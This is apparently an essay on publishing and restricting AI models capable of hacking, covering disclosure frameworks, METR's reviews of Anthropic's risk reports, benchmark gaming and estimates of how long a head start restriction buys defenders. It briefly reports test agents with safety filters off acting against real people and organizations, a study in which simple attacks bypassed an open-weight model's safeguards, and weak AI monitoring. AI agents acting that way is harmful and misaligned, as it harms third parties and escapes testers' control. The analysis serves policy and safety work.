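Much of the debate about publishing AI research has borrowed its terms from software security. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, it called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics also drew on software security to argue for openness. Two students at Brown University rebuilt and published GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months. A team at the University of Washington published a fake news generator so that others could build defenses against such text, and argued that malicious people could easily build their own.

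Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that these arguments carry over to AI. In their framework, a publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. It helps defenders under the same conditions, but only if an effective defense also exists and is easy enough to spread. Publication makes the most difference to people skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Publishing code matters most to less skilled people, and publishing a trained model matters most to those who can't afford to train one.

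Publishing software flaws does well by these criteria. A maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Someone else would probably have found the flaw anyway. AI misuse, by contrast, often exploits social habits that no patch can change, such as trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

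Hacking ability falls between these two cases. Because its targets are programs, the reply that defenders can patch them is much stronger than it is for faked voices, and the old rules still suit any particular flaw a model finds. But patching that flaw does not stop the model from finding another, so releasing a model that is good at hacking is more like publishing a general method of attack than disclosing a flaw.

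Shevlane and Dafoe were also too optimistic about how easily software updates spread. Many organizations take weeks to install an update, even when attackers are known to be using the flaw it fixes. Where installation is that slow, even ordinary disclosure is riskier by their own criteria than they suggested.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish risky work should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and ignore the common argument that someone else would soon publish it anyway. This is good advice for a group that might agree on a rule, but weaker when a competitor has no intention of following it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that competitors' open-weight models make restricting access pointless. Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking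 countries, had just told organizations to prepare for faster attacks, and Uren took this as a sign that the agencies no longer expected to keep the ability from malicious users. Even if that is true, restricting access is still useful if a few months' delay has any value.

### Checking what developers say

For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's report on whether its models might cause serious harm by pursuing goals of their own. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because the safeguards were good. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version persuaded them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

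A reader of the public version could have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk while trusting one of the safeguards too much. Although the review was not about hacking, hacking tests have the same problem, because the developer has the best evidence and chooses what to release.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or cut any part of it, and did neither. Under a different arrangement for its November reviews, METR could disclose whether redactions had affected its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers, which protects Anthropic's business whether or not it also protects the public. METR published a list of important evidence that it could and could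 not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) likewise describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

The November arrangement would work well for hacking tests. An outside tester could confirm that a model broke into a current phone and report how often it succeeded and how much help it had, without publishing the exploit. Readers would at least know how much had been left out.

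Without such a tester, outsiders have to rely on incomplete information. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiled the public evidence about Mythos Preview while few people could use the model. Schneier's and VulnCheck's doubts about Anthropic's findings lasted for months, partly because so few details were public.

Publishing what models can do also lets people prepare. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, and that these jumps prompted international warnings in 2026. It is harder to show that warnings make anyone patch faster.

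Testers should publish their accidents too. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched off took sustained action against real people and organizations. AISI's security team interrupted the test after noticing unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026. The report gives other testers a reason to check how well their own tests are isolated.

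### What companies have to disclose

Much of what developers disclose depends on policies they write themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the public, redacted version of the report that METR reviewed, and includes a section on what Anthropic redacts. It also describes changes to two thresholds in the company's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Those thresholds concern automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons, not hacking. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does treat cybersecurity as one of the areas in which a model can become dangerous enough to require safeguards.

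A company can also weaken its own policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected that the third version of the policy dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. He also criticized a separate "frontier compliance framework" for having no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

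Laws are harder for companies to change. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They can redact information to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify what they removed, much as METR did in November. According to Amodei, Anthropic argued for a stronger version of this law.

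The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose more, but mostly to regulators. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess serious risks, report serious incidents and give the EU's AI Office their test results on request. The Act's voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, includes cyberattacks among the risks developers should assess. Companies that sign the code send the AI Office a detailed report on each of these models. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and can leave out anything that would undermine their safeguards.

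This is a sensible division for exploits and test tasks, which a regulator can examine in confidence. It helps hospitals and independent researchers less, because they still depend on what companies choose to publish. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), written shortly before the final code, found significant gaps in how both the Act and the code covered open-weight models. A disclosure rule can require the developer of such a model to describe its hacking ability, but the description doesn't limit what people do with their copies.

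### When a test becomes a target

Developers who compete on a public test have a reason to train for it. In most fields, the worst result is a misleading score. With hacking tests, training on similar tasks may also make a model better at breaking into real systems. The score exaggerates the model's ability if it has only memorized answers, but if it has learned the general skill, the score is accurate and the test has helped create the danger it was meant to warn about.

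Zhipu promoted GLM-5.3 with its score on CyberGym, which made the model look much stronger than a wider set of results did. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Epoch AI also placed it six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. The model may be unusually good at the kind of problem CyberGym contains, or Zhipu may have focused on such problems in training.

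Keeping every test secret would also leave fewer people able to notice faults. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight AI benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. Those benchmarks were not necessarily about hacking, but a secret hacking test can have the same faults. A tester could publish the method, a few sample tasks, and the old tasks that every good model now solves, while keeping new tasks private and letting a second tester inspect them.

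Published results can also show others what is possible. Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, ranks models on a "Cyber Weapon Index" and updated the ranking when new models came out. In its report, Booz Allen says that a leading model can carry out every stage of an attack on a real network, and calls on the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch". A foreign government could decide to pursue the same goal, much as DARPA's 2016 contest inspired imitations in China.

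Ordinary criminals probably learn less from a ranking. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, approves of the index's fairly simple design because real attacks are much simpler than most contest puzzles. Sanabria had seen little evidence that attackers commonly use AI to create zero-days, and thinks they don't need to while years-old flaws still work. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job, and they would hear about that from one another without reading a contractor's report.

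The risk from advertising therefore depends on who sees the result and what is new in it. The first proof that something is possible may persuade a government to spend money, but when a tenth model does the same thing, its published score is mostly useful to people deciding how soon to patch.

### How much time does a delay buy?

Anthropic described the restricted release of Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders. The length of that head start depends on how soon someone releases a comparable model without effective safeguards. Published estimates range from about four to seven months.

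*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's July study, which compared release dates, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for the models AISI tested through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on 70 short tasks and got about as far as a model from November 2025 on the simulated networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

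The estimated head start also depends on the date it is counted from. Mantell and Stewart, writing on October 23, compared GLM-5.3 with the top closed models of six to seven months before that date, which would be about when Mythos Preview appeared. But Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and six to seven months before that was January or February, well before Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as comparable in their ability to build complete exploits. On that view, Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, had a head start of a little over four months.

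Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers also noted that defenders can use GLM-5.3.

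How much a delay helps depends on how long patching takes. Suppose defenders get early access on day 0, makers need 14 days to patch a flaw (the average for serious bugs found by Mythos), and users then take either 43 days (the median in Verizon's study) or 120 days to install the patch. To protect users before an equally good open-weight model arrives, defenders would have to find the flaw within the following number of days.

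| Open-weight models arrive after | Users install in 43 days | Users install in 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 65 days | Too late from the start |
| 6 months | 126 days | 49 days |
| 7 months | 156 days | 79 days |

By Epoch AI's estimate, defenders of promptly updated software have four or five months to search for vulnerabilities, long enough to find many. For equipment that takes four months to update, they have less than three months, and at the low end of AISI's range they have no time to search.

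The calculation assumes that software makers can keep up with the reports. Companies that patch their own code mostly kept up, but volunteers could not. By November 2, almost seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. At that rate, a longer delay would protect few additional users unless someone also paid for repairs.

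Patches released after the delay ends create a new risk. Lee's Firefox test suggests that anyone with $1,000 and GLM-5.3 may be able to turn a public fix into an exploit before users get the update. In the earlier model's terms, open-weight AI shortens d, the time attackers need to use a patch, and raises q, the chance that they try. So the head start helps most in projects where a fix becomes public well before users receive it.

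In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), an advocate of open models, questioned whether the delay had been necessary. Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and there was little sign of unusual harm more than a month after its weights became public. Then, in late October, there was a wave of critical disclosures that people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software.

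No disaster followed the release of GLM-5.3, which is evidence against the most alarming predictions but weaker evidence about what an April release would have done. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, Glasswing's partners had been searching their products for months and had fixed some of the worst flaws. An open release in April would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day. Lambert also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get people to visit a prepared website, which could then copy files from their computers. Luring people to a website takes work, but criminals have long known how to do it.

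### What carries over from the contests

A contest organizer chooses the targets, scoring, reporting rules and conditions for winning a prize. A benchmark's publisher chooses the tasks and scoring but has little control over what happens after publication.

Rewarding repair is the easiest practice to copy. The AI Cyber Challenge gave three times as many points for patching a flaw as for proving that it exists, and a benchmark could do the same. A model that found 90 of 100 flaws and correctly patched 30 would then earn 45% of the possible points. But its developer could still advertise that it found 90% of the flaws. DARPA could avoid this problem because it awarded prizes based on the combined score.

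A repair score also takes a lot of work to get right. So many wrong patches pass every automatic check that a developer who trained a model on those checks would often reward it for wrong patches. It would help to test each patch against secret proofs of the flaw, as DARPA did with proofs from rival teams, but experts would still have to read the results. A government that wants to know whether a model could shut down a power company needs an attack score, however good the model is at repair.

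A rule set in advance about who hears of new flaws works whenever a tester controls the search. An AI developer that tests its model on real software can promise to tell the software's makers first, and an outside evaluator can make this a condition of its work. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Such findings help users only if maintainers receive the details before attackers do, and in China the state may also have a claim to those details. The rule has no effect on people who download the model and run their own searches. A license could require them to report what they find, but criminals would ignore it.

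Most benchmarks use invented programs or flaws that already have patches, so there are no new flaws to report. The nearest equivalent to reporting is to leave out flaws that many users have not yet patched, or to wait before publishing a working exploit.

Contest organizers can also choose targets whose owners are able to fix them, as the AI Cyber Challenge did with maintained open-source projects. A benchmark author can choose the same projects, but a model that learns to find flaws in them can do the same to an abandoned router or a hospital device that nobody updates. AISI's private networks avoid exposing anyone's product, but the July incident shows that even a government tester can lose control of the targets when agents have internet access. Such tests therefore require isolation, and anyone who publishes a difficult attack benchmark should explain how to run it safely.

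The companies that develop the models should be the main ones to pay for repairs before release, because they control the release date and have money, while a university group that publishes a benchmark usually has neither. Patches for the roughly 4,460 reports from Anthropic that maintainers had not fixed by November would cost about $7 million to $15 million, based on what the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge spent per correct patch. This estimate is rough because some of the reports are wrong and real flaws are often harder to fix than those planted for the competition. It also leaves out the maintainers' time, which is scarcer than computing and would need separate funding.

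A developer that pays for repairs and waits for them also risks a rival releasing a similar model first. A fixed period of early access is easier to sustain than a promise to wait until every repair is finished. The period should be long enough to patch the most widely used software, but no longer than the developer's likely lead over open-weight models. Funding will not help with products whose makers have gone out of business, and attackers can search those products for flaws with open-weight models too.
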